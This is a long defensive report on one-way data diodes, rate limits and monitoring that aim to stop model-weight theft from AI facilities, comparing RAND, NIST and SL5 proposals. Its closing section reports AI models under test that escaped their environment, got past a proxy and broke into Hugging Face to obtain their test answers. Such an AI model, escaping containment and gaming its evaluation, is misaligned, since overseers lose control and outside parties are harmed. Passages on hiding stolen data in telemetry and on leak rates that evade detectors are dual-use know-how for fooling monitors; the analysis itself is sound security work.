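Tampering before delivery is harder to notice than an extra cable. Arbit requires a trusted person to deliver its module with a paper installation guide. The Dutch manufacturer sends its manual separately from the device, over a secure electronic channel, and includes instructions for checking that nobody has altered the unit. If the diode's input should never emit light, as with Arbit's, staff can also check for light by connecting an optical power meter to the input. They should repeat this check, and trace every cable from both servers, whenever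 someone has worked on the equipment.

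## What a one-way exit protects and what can still leave

A data diode on the telemetry line blocks all traffic from the monitoring centre to the facility. Whether a diode should point outward depends on what the owner most wants to protect, and two security models from the 1970s lead to opposite conclusions.

### Two rules that point opposite ways

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed their model for the US Air Force, which wanted to protect secrets on shared computers. The model gives every program and file a secrecy level. A program at level p may read a file at level f only if p ≥ f, and may write to it only if p ≤ f. Without the rule on writing, a program that had read a secret could copy it into a file that anyone can open. With both rules, information can move only to programs and files at least as secret as its source.

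Kenneth Biba reversed the inequalities to protect integrity. His levels measure how much a program or file can be trusted. A program may read only files at its own level or above, and write only to files at its own level or below. False or harmful data therefore can't spread to anything more trusted than its source.

Story and den Besten explain that under Bell-LaPadula, a system's secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken it over if no information can leave, while under Biba, less trusted systems can't corrupt a system that receives nothing from them. An intelligence agency therefore points its diode inward, so that a secret network can receive ordinary reports but send nothing back. A power station points its diode outward, because its readings are not very secret but interference with its controls could be disastrous.

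An AI facility has both problems. Its weights are secret, and a saboteur who got data in could damage a training run.

| Connection to the outside | Can secrets leave through it? | Can harmful data enter through it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Diode pointing inward | No | Yes |
| Diode pointing outward | Yes | No |
| Two diodes pointing opposite ways | Yes | Yes |

Only a facility with no connection obeys both rules. A developer that sends telemetry to an outside centre makes an exception to Bell-LaPadula. The model allows exceptions for "trusted subjects", programs that may write to a lower level because someone has established that they release only what they should. A diode can't check whether data should be released, so the developer needs something else that can.

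### What the outward diode blocks

Suppose an attacker on the internet takes over the monitoring centre. With an outward diode, they can't use the telemetry line to log in to the facility, search its computers for flaws, install malware or switch off a cooling pump. If the line had a firewall instead, one flaw in the firewall's software might allow all of these.

An attacker can still get malware in by other routes, such as a bribed employee or a tampered device. The malware then has to work without instructions, as Stuxnet could, because its owner can't reach it over the telemetry line. This is a real obstacle, since intruders usually find their way around a network by trial and error. A state with years to prepare could overcome it by learning the layout from an insider and rehearsing on a copy of the network.

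Once the malware has found the weights, it can send them out through the diode. It can largely make up for the lack of acknowledgements by sending everything twice, as legitimate software does. The thief also has to collect the data, either at the monitoring centre or from the line leading to it. If the centre is connected to the internet, collecting the data may be the easier part of the theft.

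So adding an outward diode to a previously isolated facility makes it easier for secrets to leave. Replacing a firewall with a diode removes a way in, but data can still leave about as easily. This protects the weights only indirectly, because fewer attackers get far enough to steal them.

### A terminal that only receives

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement, for AI terminals in places such as hospitals and banks. The terminal runs its own model and has no ordinary network connection. Data reaches it by television or satellite broadcast, or through an inward diode, and its output leaves only as images on a screen.

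Srinivasan and Vasu argue that an attacker with no physical presence nearby has no interface to attack. A worm can't spread to the terminal over a network, and someone who has broken into the hospital's other computers can't move on to it. Patient records on the terminal have no network path out. Srinivasan and Vasu don't claim that the terminal would resist someone in the room, or that its hardware and software have no faults.

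Harmful data can still come in. A malformed broadcast could exploit a flaw in the program that decodes it, and a false update could replace the terminal's model with a poisoned one. The terminal therefore has to check a digital signature on everything it receives before any other software processes it. Srinivasan and Vasu accept that this check, rather than the one-way channel, guarantees security. This is clearest when the terminal uses a diode, because the server that feeds the diode may be on a network that a remote attacker can reach. Their argument also assumes that elliptic-curve cryptography is sound, which the warnings of December 2026 make less certain. One of their three configurations relies on software to block outgoing traffic, so it is not physically one-way. The design has a provisional patent application, and Srinivasan works for the company that developed it.

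The terminal suits an owner who is mainly worried about data getting out. It would be of little use to a monitoring centre, which would never receive any data from it.

### What still has to come in

A facility with only an outward diode can't download software updates or new training data. Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to stay in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes automated screening. People review whatever the screening flags. The developer also records which version of the screening software examined each item, so it can recheck old data when detection improves.

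Code faces stricter rules. Nothing may run inside a weight enclave until the developer has tested and signed it, and programmers can't write and run code there interactively. A signature shows who approved a program but doesn't prove that the program is harmless. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, which signed the update and sent it to thousands of customers.

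Training data is harder to check than code because a poisoned document may look like any other. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Bringing the data in through an inward diode would stop secrets from leaving by the same route, but it would not keep poisoned documents out.

Clocks are an easier problem. Computers usually set their clocks by asking a time server and measuring how long the reply takes, which is impossible if no reply can return. A satellite navigation receiver provides the time without sending anything, but someone nearby with a transmitter could imitate the signal. If they moved the facility's clocks forward by a year, its certificates would appear to have expired and its encryptors could no longer negotiate connections. A local atomic clock avoids this risk. One accurate to one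 part in 10¹¹ would drift by about 0.3 milliseconds a year, so staff would rarely need to reset it.

With a one-way exit, the monitoring centre might see that a pump has stopped but be unable to start the spare. Automatic controls inside the facility therefore have to handle urgent alarms, and on-site staff have to handle the rest. The centre can also telephone the staff, which creates a return channel that depends on human judgement, since staff can refuse a request. An impostor could abuse this channel, so staff should return each call on a known number and accept only requests from a short list. If the list has 16 entries, a call conveys at most four bits.

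Files that staff carry in break Biba's rule just as files sent in over a cable would. Story and den Besten consider diodes safer and easier to use than USB drives. A disk that enters and later leaves is also a two-way channel. A person could carry out 2 TB on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The example's telemetry line would take 18.5 days to send that much. The developer can keep disk transfers one-way by destroying each disk after copying its contents.

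### Two diodes facing opposite ways

A developer who installs one diode for telemetry and another for updates to meet all these needs creates a two-way channel. An attacker could hide a command in an incoming file, and malware inside could put its response in the telemetry. Even if each diode worked perfectly, neither Bell-LaPadula's guarantee nor Biba's would hold for the facility as a whole.

A pair of diodes, one in each direction, can still be safer than an ordinary connection if the operator treats the two directions as separate problems. Incoming files can go through staging and signature checks, while outgoing messages pass through a slow line with strict rules on their format. Screening also slows an attacker. If it takes a day, the attacker can send one command and receive one answer per day, so an intrusion that needed 1,000 such exchanges would take almost three years. This benefit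 disappears if the operator lets the two lines carry a live connection, as some commercial products allow.

### The outbound rate limit

A diode doesn't restrict what data leaves, so the simplest way to protect large secrets is to limit the amount. Thiergart and colleagues require an outbound rate limit for weight enclaves, which caps the flow into the rest of the developer's own network. The same method would work on a telemetry line to the outside.

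The assumption that models are far larger than permitted outputs holds for the example's 2 TB model but not for a 10 GB model, which could leave at 10 Mbit/s in a little over two hours.

Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set its limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They also suggest ways to reduce the bandwidth needed. The developer can put systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send only the outline of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out elsewhere.

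The limit has to be a physical property of the line. Common commercial diodes start at 100 Mbit/s, so if the operator relied on the sending proxy to keep to 10 Mbit/s, an intruder who took over the proxy could use the full speed and copy out the 2 TB model in under two days. The limit also has to cover all exits together, since ten lines of 10 Mbit/s add up to 100 Mbit/s.

### How long a theft takes

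Copying the example's whole model at 10 Mbit/s takes 18.5 days, but a thief may not need to send it at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can be compressed much further for theft than for everyday use, because a thief can spend time repairing the model afterwards. They estimate that compression can make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller.

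The lower end of this range has better support. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, cut from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then retrained, lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse at 1.52 bits, scoring 48.5% on a test where the original scores about 70%, although it received far less retraining. The higher end is based on how closely a larger model's compressed parameters matched the originals, and Brown and colleagues did not show that a model compressed this far still works well. They did find that larger models seemed easier to compress, which is a problem for developers trying to protect them.

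The example's model already uses eight bits per parameter, so the saving would be smaller than the headline figures. The model would shrink to 288 GB at 1.15 bits per parameter and to 25 GB at 0.1 bits, the most extreme case Brown and colleagues consider.

Slower theft gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The last column of the table assumes p is 1%.

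| What leaves | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 kbit/s | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5.1 years | 1 in 120 million |
| Model at 1.15 bits per parameter | 38 minutes | 2.7 days | 266 days | 7% |
| Model at 0.1 bits per parameter | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 79% |
| Algorithmic secret, 1 MB | 8 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | Almost certain |

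The fixed 1% is a simplification. A well-hidden theft that nobody notices in the first month may be no easier to notice in the tenth.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) groups thefts by how long they take. The fastest are over before anyone can respond. Those that take days or weeks give security staff a chance to intervene, and those that take months or years may yield a model no longer worth having. At 10 Mbit/s, stealing the example's uncompressed model would take days or weeks, so the outcome would depend on how alert the staff are.

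The developer should also account for compression when setting the limit. A limit of 1.85 Mbit/s makes a theft last 100 days only if the thief has to send all 2 TB. If the weights can be compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, the limit has to be 266 kbit/s to make the theft last as long. Brown and colleagues also tested a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the theft.

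None of these limits protects the 1 MB secret. Slowing the line from 10 Mbit/s to 100 kbit/s makes the model take years longer to steal, but the secret only 79 seconds longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an algorithmic idea is and how hard it is to steal.

### Data hidden in ordinary telemetry

An intruder who sent raw weights over the telemetry line might soon be noticed, because the monitoring centre would receive gibberish instead of logs. A more careful intruder would hide the data in messages that look normal, a technique called steganography. A compromised computer can hide data in any detail it can vary without making the message look wrong, and a detail with n equally plausible values can carry log₂ n bits.

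Suppose the facility has 10,000 temperature sensors that report every second to a hundredth of a degree. The last two digits change constantly, and nobody looks at them. They have 100 possible values, so each reading can carry 6.6 bits, and all the sensors together can carry 66 kbit/s. That is enough to send the 1 MB secret in two minutes, although the whole model would take more than seven years. Free text in log messages can carry more data, and so can the order and timing of messages.

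Fixed formats reduce how much data can leave. The 200-byte log message about the failed pump has 1,600 bits. If the developer replaces it with one of 256 event codes and one of 4,096 device numbers, the message needs only 20 bits. This reduces 10 Mbit/s of such messages to 125 kbit/s, so the developer can also install a much slower line.

Aggregation reduces the leak rate further. If the facility sends one average temperature a minute, rounded to one of 16 values, an intruder who controlled that figure could send four bits a minute. The 1 MB secret would then take almost four years to send, so strict enough limits can protect some small secrets. But a page of 2,000 characters would still get out in under three days. The monitoring centre could also no longer tell which rack was overheating. One compromise is to send averages routinely and details only when a reading crosses a threshold.

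A guard can enforce these rules before messages reach the diode. It can reject values outside their normal range, then copy only the approved values into a new message and send it at a fixed time. This removes anything hidden in the original message's layout or timing, but the guard can't distinguish a true temperature from a false but plausible one. The guard also has to read each message before encryption, and it runs software that an intruder could attack. According to the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, off-the-shelf products generally don't offer the most advanced filtering.

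Volume accounting compares how much data leaves the facility with how much it normally sends. If the example's line usually carries 2 Mbit/s, an intruder who filled the remaining 8 Mbit/s could copy the model out in 23 days, but traffic would rise fivefold. To stay within a normal variation of 1%, the intruder could send only 20 kbit/s, and copying the model would take 25 years. At that rate, the 1 MB secret would still take less than seven minutes. Volume accounting also does not detect an intruder who replaces genuine telemetry with stolen data instead of adding to it.

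| Measure | What it mainly stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats | Data hidden in free text and unused fields | False values that fit the format |
| Aggregation | Data hidden in individual readings | A few bits in each average |
| A guard that rewrites messages | Data hidden in layout, order and timing | False but plausible values |
| Volume accounting | Large additional transfers | Data that replaces genuine telemetry |

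The developer can test how well these measures work by trying to get harmless data past them. The standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on calls for such tests at regular intervals.

For small secrets, the choice of which computers send telemetry matters more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, meaning that as few people and computers as possible should have each idea. A developer can apply this to telemetry by connecting the diode to the network that runs the cooling and power, and keeping that network separate from the one with the source code. Malware on the training computers could then affect the telemetry only indirectly, for example by varying the processors' workload to change the power readings. At an assumed rate of one bit a minute, leaking a page of text would take 11 days. Logs from the training computers are much riskier,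 so the developer may prefer to keep them inside the facility.

### Limits on what a model sends out

A facility that serves outside users must also let out the model's answers, which can amount to far more data than telemetry. Most of the recent research on limiting exfiltration concerns this route.

A trusted computer can check a model's answers, which it can't do with telemetry. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the trusted computer runs the same prompt with the same seed, it should produce almost the same answer. Differences may be a sign of hidden data, or they may be harmless, because processors round numbers slightly differently. With a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that this check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data, which would slow a thief down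 more than 200 times. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

Detection depends on how the operator turns differences into alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 method with an alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous. This alarm went off on nearly every innocent stream of answers and entirely missed the simpler of two kinds of leak. Their own detector, which adds up evidence over many answers, caught the simpler leaks after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the tests.

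Some slower leaks by an attacker who knew the seed escaped detection for all 250 answers in the test. On one of the four models, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected. At that rate, a facility that generated 100 billion tokens a day would leak 375 MB a day. Stealing the example's model would take more than 14 years, but stealing a 1 MB secret would take less than four minutes. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates may be slow enough to hinder the theft of weights but do not prevent that of small secrets.

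The operator can't check telemetry by rerunning a computation with the same seed, because a past temperature can't be measured again. The closest equivalent is a second, separately wired sensor whose readings the operator can compare with the reported ones.

Another approach is to compress legitimate traffic so that the limit on outgoing data can be lower. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Text compresses much better than model weights usually do, so a tight limit restricts legitimate use less than theft. The paper's lossless method reduced chatbot answers to about 9% of their original size, half the size that the same method achieved without specialised training.

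Their most extreme design keeps the strongest model behind a very strict output limit and lets it answer only yes or no. A smaller model outside drafts a reply, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions and revises the draft. If users submitted 100 million problems a day, the strong model would send out one billion bits a day, and stealing 2 TB through its answers would take 44 years. Stealing the 1 MB secret would still take only about 12 minutes.

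The loss of quality is considerable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the small model corrected its answers to 7.9% of the questions that only the large model had got right, compared with 6.5% when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in practice. The design is therefore better evidence that very little data can be useful than that people would want to use such a service.

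### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems where its weights are stored. The limits were part of its ASL-3 security measures, which aim to stop most attackers but not the most capable states. Anthropic called the limits more experimental than its other measures. Setting them had an early benefit, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before someone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step towards this.

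In an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic again listed bandwidth limits among its most notable controls. It said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. These measures were still not meant to stop attacks by states with new chains of software flaws.

Neither document gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The 2026 report describes network-level restrictions and doesn't mention diodes or a hardware cap. If software enforces the limits, an intruder who took over the right machine might be able to raise them. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the details. The statements are evidence that a leading developer uses the idea, but they don't show how well it works.

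### Why the receiver should not trust telemetry

An outward diode protects the facility from the monitoring centre but leaves the centre open to attack from the facility. Biba's rule allowing data to flow outward is based on the assumption that the facility is the more trustworthy side, which is no longer true once an intruder is inside. The intruder could then send messages designed to exploit a flaw in the centre's software. In 2021, for example, programmers discovered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, that let attackers take over many servers by getting a certain kind of text into their logs.

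A thief who took over the centre could forward stolen data to the internet. If a contractor runs the centre for several customers, the thief might also be able to gain access to their systems.

The receiving proxy should therefore do as little as possible with each message. Srinivasan and Vasu's rule of checking signatures before anything else helps keep out forged messages from someone who has tapped the line, but not from an intruder who controls the computer that signs them. Short messages in a fixed format are safer because the program that reads them can be very simple. They also leave no room for written instructions that could mislead an AI system reading the logs. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a similar danger from outside data meant to compromise AI systems doing security work.

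Well-formed telemetry can also be false. Stuxnet played back recordings of normal readings while it damaged the centrifuges, so the operators saw nothing wrong. A monitoring centre can check the facility's reports against a source the intruder doesn't control, such as the electricity supplier's meter.

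## Where these devices are used and what AI facility designs propose

Armed forces were among the first customers for inline network encryptors. The US Department of Defense runs SIPRNet, its network for secret data, over long-distance lines that also carry less sensitive traffic. Encryptors at each site keep the secret traffic unreadable to everyone else on those lines. NSA certifies Type 1 devices for this purpose, and its rules also let agencies encrypt traffic twice, with two nested commercial devices. An AI developer that connects two data centres has much the same need to protect sensitive traffic on shared lines.

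The main users of diodes are armed forces and intelligence agencies, which usually use them to let data into a network but not out, and nuclear plants and factories, which use them to let data out but not in.

### Transfers between classification levels

In its security manual for government networks, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, treats a diode as protection for the more highly classified of two connected systems. A diode carries data only one way, so incoming and outgoing data need separate paths.

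The US government has a stricter rule for networks it considers high-threat, which may include the internet or an allied country's network. Its "Raise the Bar" guidelines require all traffic to or from such a network to cross a hardware-enforced one-way device, according to *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, a page from the diode manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense. Two-way communication is still possible, but each direction needs its own device and checks.

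### Nuclear plants

US regulations require nuclear plants to protect their digital systems against attacks up to the "design-basis threat", the strongest attack a plant must be able to withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes guides on how to comply, beginning with *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010). The guide's model architecture has five security levels, and data may flow only outward from the two most protected ones. Managers in the plant's offices can see readings from the reactor, but nothing on the office network can reach the reactor's controls. Plants usually enforce the one-way flow with a data diode or an air gap.

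The guide is not binding. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft published in June, repeats that plants may use other methods that satisfy the regulations. It also sets out an alternative to the older approach. Under this alternative, a plant first analyses the accidents and intrusions an attacker could cause, then matches its protections to the systems that matter most.

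In 2010 the NRC's commissioners extended its rules beyond the reactor to other plant equipment that affects radiological safety. An AI developer might similarly include cooling equipment in its security boundary, since an attacker who stopped the cooling could halt a training run without touching the computers.

### The 2026 guidance on industrial connections

In January 2026, Britain's NCSC published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* jointly with the US agencies CISA and the FBI and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance lists goals and sets no minimum requirements.

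The agencies want owners to justify each connection in writing before they build it, and to name a senior person responsible for the risk. They also want every connection to start from inside the plant, so that no port on the boundary accepts connections from outside. This protects less than a diode does, because once a computer inside has opened an ordinary connection, the computer at the other end can send data back through it.

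The agencies recommend allowing only outbound traffic where possible. The simplest version uses UDP, which needs no replies, and network rules that block incoming traffic. For high-threat or high-risk sites, they suggest considering hardware such as a data diode, because a wrong setting cannot restore two-way traffic through it.

The agencies also warn owners that a diode ensures only the direction of the data. For two-way traffic between networks that don't trust each other, they recommend a "cross domain solution", a set of controls that check the data at several levels, with hardware at the most important points. Using a diode to bring in untrusted files and then a program to make them safe doesn't qualify as one, because a file could exploit a flaw in the program. The agencies expect hardware to check the file's structure before the program processes it.

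They advise against using two diodes in opposite directions with software on the trusted side managing a two-way exchange, a design they call an "anti-pattern".

The agencies suggest using a diode to bring logs into an isolated security monitoring network, an arrangement that would suit an AI facility's monitoring centre. If the centre has no outbound connection, an intruder who hides stolen data in the telemetry still has to get it out of the centre. But the centre's staff have to work on site and can't forward an alarm by email.

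The agencies also advise owners to plan how to isolate a site during an attack. A site with diodes may be able to keep sending telemetry after closing every other connection, so staff can still see what the equipment is doing. The agencies recommend extra checks during isolation to confirm that the readings are within the expected range.

This advice suits a power station better than an AI facility. A power station under attack loses little if its readings leak, but an intruder in an AI facility may be trying to send data out, and could send a small secret in less than a second. A developer that suspects an intruder on its training computers may therefore want to cut the telemetry line first, or restrict it to a few alarms from the cooling system.

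### How widely operators use diodes

Reliable figures for the number of diodes in service are hard to find. The closest is a statement by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, that every US nuclear plant isolates its key control systems with an air gap or a hardware device. The statement groups the two together, so it can't be used to count diodes. Diodes seem to be uncommon in ordinary data centres.

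One reason is that many programs need return traffic, so they fail across a basic diode. Garland Technology, a diode vendor, repeats a warning about this from Australia's signals intelligence agency.

Remote repair is another obstacle, because equipment suppliers often want to log in from their own offices to diagnose faults, and a diode makes this impossible. The NCSC guidance allows remote access through an intermediate server that relays and records the session. Many operators will find that easier than flying in a technician.

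Price also deters buyers, as commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US defence research programmes, sponsored a demonstration of a cheaper model from Fend. It was meant to give managers energy and water data from military sites while keeping the protection of an air gap. The device communicates directly with industrial equipment, which makes it easier to set up.

Data centre operators also face few rules that require them to buy a data diode. FAI found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed with AI training in mind. An operator can comply with them and still send its telemetry through a firewall.

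### Certification, practice and results

Certification is part of the case for diodes. A laboratory can confirm that a device carries data in only one direction, but how much of the product is evaluated varies. ST Engineering (2022) submitted a gateway that ensures one-way transmission at the physical level. OPSWAT (2024) submitted the software that sends and receives data in its NetWall diode, and excluded the management interface and settings database from the evaluation. A buyer who knows only that both products went through Common Criteria could easily miss this difference.

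The rest of the case for diodes comes from official advice and long practice. This evidence is useful because the agencies that wrote the 2026 guidance also investigate real attacks, but it doesn't show how many break-ins diodes have prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar sites with and without diodes, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. US nuclear plants have to report certain cyberattacks to the NRC, but if all of them isolate their controls, there is no comparison group. Sites with diodes also tend to have better guards and stricter staff rules, which might explain any difference in break-ins.

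For encryptors, results would be even harder to measure, because an eavesdropper who succeeds leaves no trace on the line.

### Power and cooling data

Data centre operators usually keep the machines that run power and cooling on a separate network from their customers' computers. But the two networks are rarely completely separate outside military sites, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026). Staff carry files between them on USB drives, and programs exchange data through software interfaces or web portals. Much of this data changes slowly, and operators may share it only once a week or once a quarter.

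AI computers are changing this because their power use rises and falls sharply, and operators want readings every minute or every second to see how much power and cooling they have left. Readings this frequent require a connection that stays open.

A diode would sit at the edge of the power and cooling network and let data flow only outward. The NCSC guidance describes a suitable arrangement. A plant usually stores its readings in a database called a historian. A one-way link copies this data to a second historian in a buffer network, and people outside query the copy. In the worked example, site A's pumps and power meters would report to a historian in the building, and the telemetry line would carry new readings to its copy. An analyst at the monitoring centre could then look up last month's temperatures without sending anything to site A.

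The servers need more care because their monitoring hardware can also control them. Guo and Tomlinson explain that each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that reports temperature, power use and fan speed. It can also switch the server off, change how it starts up and install new firmware. These controllers share a management network, so if an administrator extended that network to the outside monitoring centre, an attacker there might gain control of every server. A computer inside the facility should therefore collect the readings and send only those the centre needs through the diode.

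Uptime Intelligence mentions a global company that rents out data centre space and is exploring diodes. The company hopes to monitor spare power and cooling at all its sites and move AI work to wherever there is room. Diodes could carry the power and cooling readings out of each site, but an order to move work has to enter by another route.

A diode would probably not suit a system that uses AI to direct cooling to processors before they heat up. Uptime Intelligence expects such systems to require a continuous two-way connection between the racks' power equipment and the cooling controller. In a pilot by Phaidra, CoreWeave, Nvidia and Applied Digital, reported in March 2026, the system reduced temperature spikes by 75–80% and responded in under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for the standard controls.

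An operator could keep that whole loop inside the facility and send a copy of the readings out through a diode. But such detailed readings would let malware on the training computers signal faster by changing the workload. A page of text that would take 11 days to leak at one bit a minute would take less than two days at one bit every 10 seconds.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design is the most developed proposal for using diodes to protect an AI model. It describes a purpose-built facility that runs a finished model and is meant to meet SL5. Engineers would divide the facility into partitions, place data diodes at the partition boundaries, and use formally verified protocols for messages that cross them.

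Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design always follows its rules, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample of cases. An engineer might prove that only plain text of up to 4,000 characters can leave the facility as an answer. If the facility sent out a million answers of that length a day, an intruder who controlled every character would need 500 days to copy the example's 2 TB model.

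The same proof would do little to protect a small secret, since 250 answers could hold 1 MB. It also could not show that a given answer is honest. A proof depends on its assumptions too, such as that the manufacturer built the chip as designed. RAND's method tries to reduce this problem by working the design out in steps, from the overall purpose down to individual circuits, with as few features as possible.

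A facility that takes in prompts and sends out answers needs diodes in both directions, unless staff carry either the prompts or the answers on disks. Such a two-way setup resembles the paired diodes that the 2026 guidance warns against. Whether it is safer than those depends on what checks the messages. RAND relies on small, verified components, whereas the guidance warns about ordinary software that handles untrusted data on the trusted side.

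RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software makes flaws harder to correct and would rule out most research. RAND considers the technology ready but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the facility is still only a proposal.

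### NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson describe a much more open facility, similar to the AI data centres that companies already run. Users send requests and receive answers through an AI gateway in the access zone. Separate data transfer machines bring in datasets and can also send data and models to outside parties.

Their draft relies mainly on monitoring and software controls at these exits, and doesn't include data diodes. It says that protecting training data and complying with the law sometimes require an air gap, and that some high-security centres can limit the rate of traffic through their incoming and outgoing gateways. It recommends recording users' requests and the model's answers, partly to detect people who query a model to imitate it. These records wouldn't stop a leak, though they might help investigators trace it.

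The draft leaves power and cooling systems to a separate project, so it gives no advice on where their telemetry should go. It warns that attackers could intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together, but its list of possible solutions, which Guo and Tomlinson call incomplete, has no measure specifically for those links. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and may add to it.

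Comer and Young would probably expect little from NIST's approach, because they concluded from their own design work that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits. But existing operators can adopt parts of NIST's approach without rebuilding their facilities or giving up most of their customers.

### The SL5 ban and a possible way round it

Version 0.1 of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, from March 2026, prohibits all network connections between the SL5 network and the outside, and makes no exception for telemetry in its boundary rules. The draft reproduces a general NIST text that lists one-way hardware among the ways to control data flow, but it does not require such hardware or permit it as an exit for data. Its own additions to that text concern incoming data.

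Some telemetry might still leave without breaking the ban. The draft allows Black Zones, areas with no network path to protected information, in the same building as the protected network. If the pumps and chillers were in a Black Zone, with no data connection to the AI computers, the ban would not apply to their readings. The operator could send the readings out through a diode, which would also block outsiders from reaching the cooling controls through that connection.

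This works only as long as the two networks stay separate. A cooling system that takes live readings from the processors, as in the March pilot, would need a connection to the protected network. Even a diode that only lets data out of that network could carry secrets to the cooling system, which would then no longer be in a Black Zone. The cooling system could instead measure the temperature of the water returning from the racks, which needs no data connection but gives later warning of rising heat.

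Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several protected areas share. They expect to refine the draft considerably, so later versions may treat telemetry differently. A narrow exception for a diode with fixed message formats and a very low data rate would let outside staff monitor the equipment. It would also give malware a way to send data out, which the present rule prevents.

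### Recording everything that leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording what crosses the cluster's boundary so that an auditor can check it later. The auditor might be a regulator who wants to know whether a developer is running undeclared work.

Taps on every line between the AI computers and the outside world would compute a hash, a short digest, of all the data that passed. The auditor could later pick a period and demand the original data. If the developer handed over different data, its hash wouldn't match the one from the tap. A separate facility would then examine the data while protecting the developer's privacy.

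A hash of the data doesn't reveal messages hidden in packet timing or in the shape of the electrical signal, so the proposal adds a gateway that removes them, along with any hidden in packet headers. The proposal also doesn't rely on any processor that both the developer and the auditor would have to trust.

The developer would have to keep the original data for as long as the auditor might request it. That is easy for the example's telemetry, at 108 GB a day, but the link between its two sites could produce 4,320 TB a day in each direction. The method also detects a theft only after it happens. It could still deter an operator who expects an audit, though it would be less of a deterrent to a foreign intelligence agency.

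### What each design lets out

The proposals serve different purposes, but all of them have to settle what may leave and by what path.

| Proposal | What may leave | Path | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | The model's answers | Between partitions, with diodes and verified protocols | Design on paper |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Answers, datasets and models | Gateways in the access zone, with optional rate limits | Draft guidance, based on existing types of data centre |
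| Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 | Nothing over a network | None from the protected network | Draft standard |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* | Data that the auditor can check later | Tapped lines and a gateway that removes hidden signals | Design on paper |

None of these proposals reports a working AI data centre that sends telemetry through a diode. They rely mainly on design arguments, supported by experience with the same components elsewhere. The evidence is stronger for the diodes than for the complete facilities, because engineers have never tested RAND's combination of partitions, diodes and protocols against a determined attacker.

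For a laboratory that trains new models, the SL5 draft's ban protects secrets best but is the hardest to work under. RAND's design better suits a government that needs answers from one finished model and can wait for updates. A developer that isn't ready for either could start with a diode on its power and cooling telemetry, because this doesn't affect how researchers work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

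In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dutta's *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, written for OPSWAT, which sells diodes, reports that the models were looking for the answers to their test and found them in Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

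OpenAI had switched off some safety measures to find out how capable the models were, so the network boundary mattered more than usual. Dutta claims that diodes would have blocked the attack at every stage. The claim is much stronger for OpenAI than for Hugging Face, because the two companies needed different connections.

OpenAI's test environment got the software packages it needed from outside through a proxy, a server configured to forward only approved requests. The models got past the proxy and reached the internet. Dutta proposes keeping the packages on a server inside the environment and updating it through a diode that only lets data in. This would have closed the route the models took, since nothing inside could have sent a request out.

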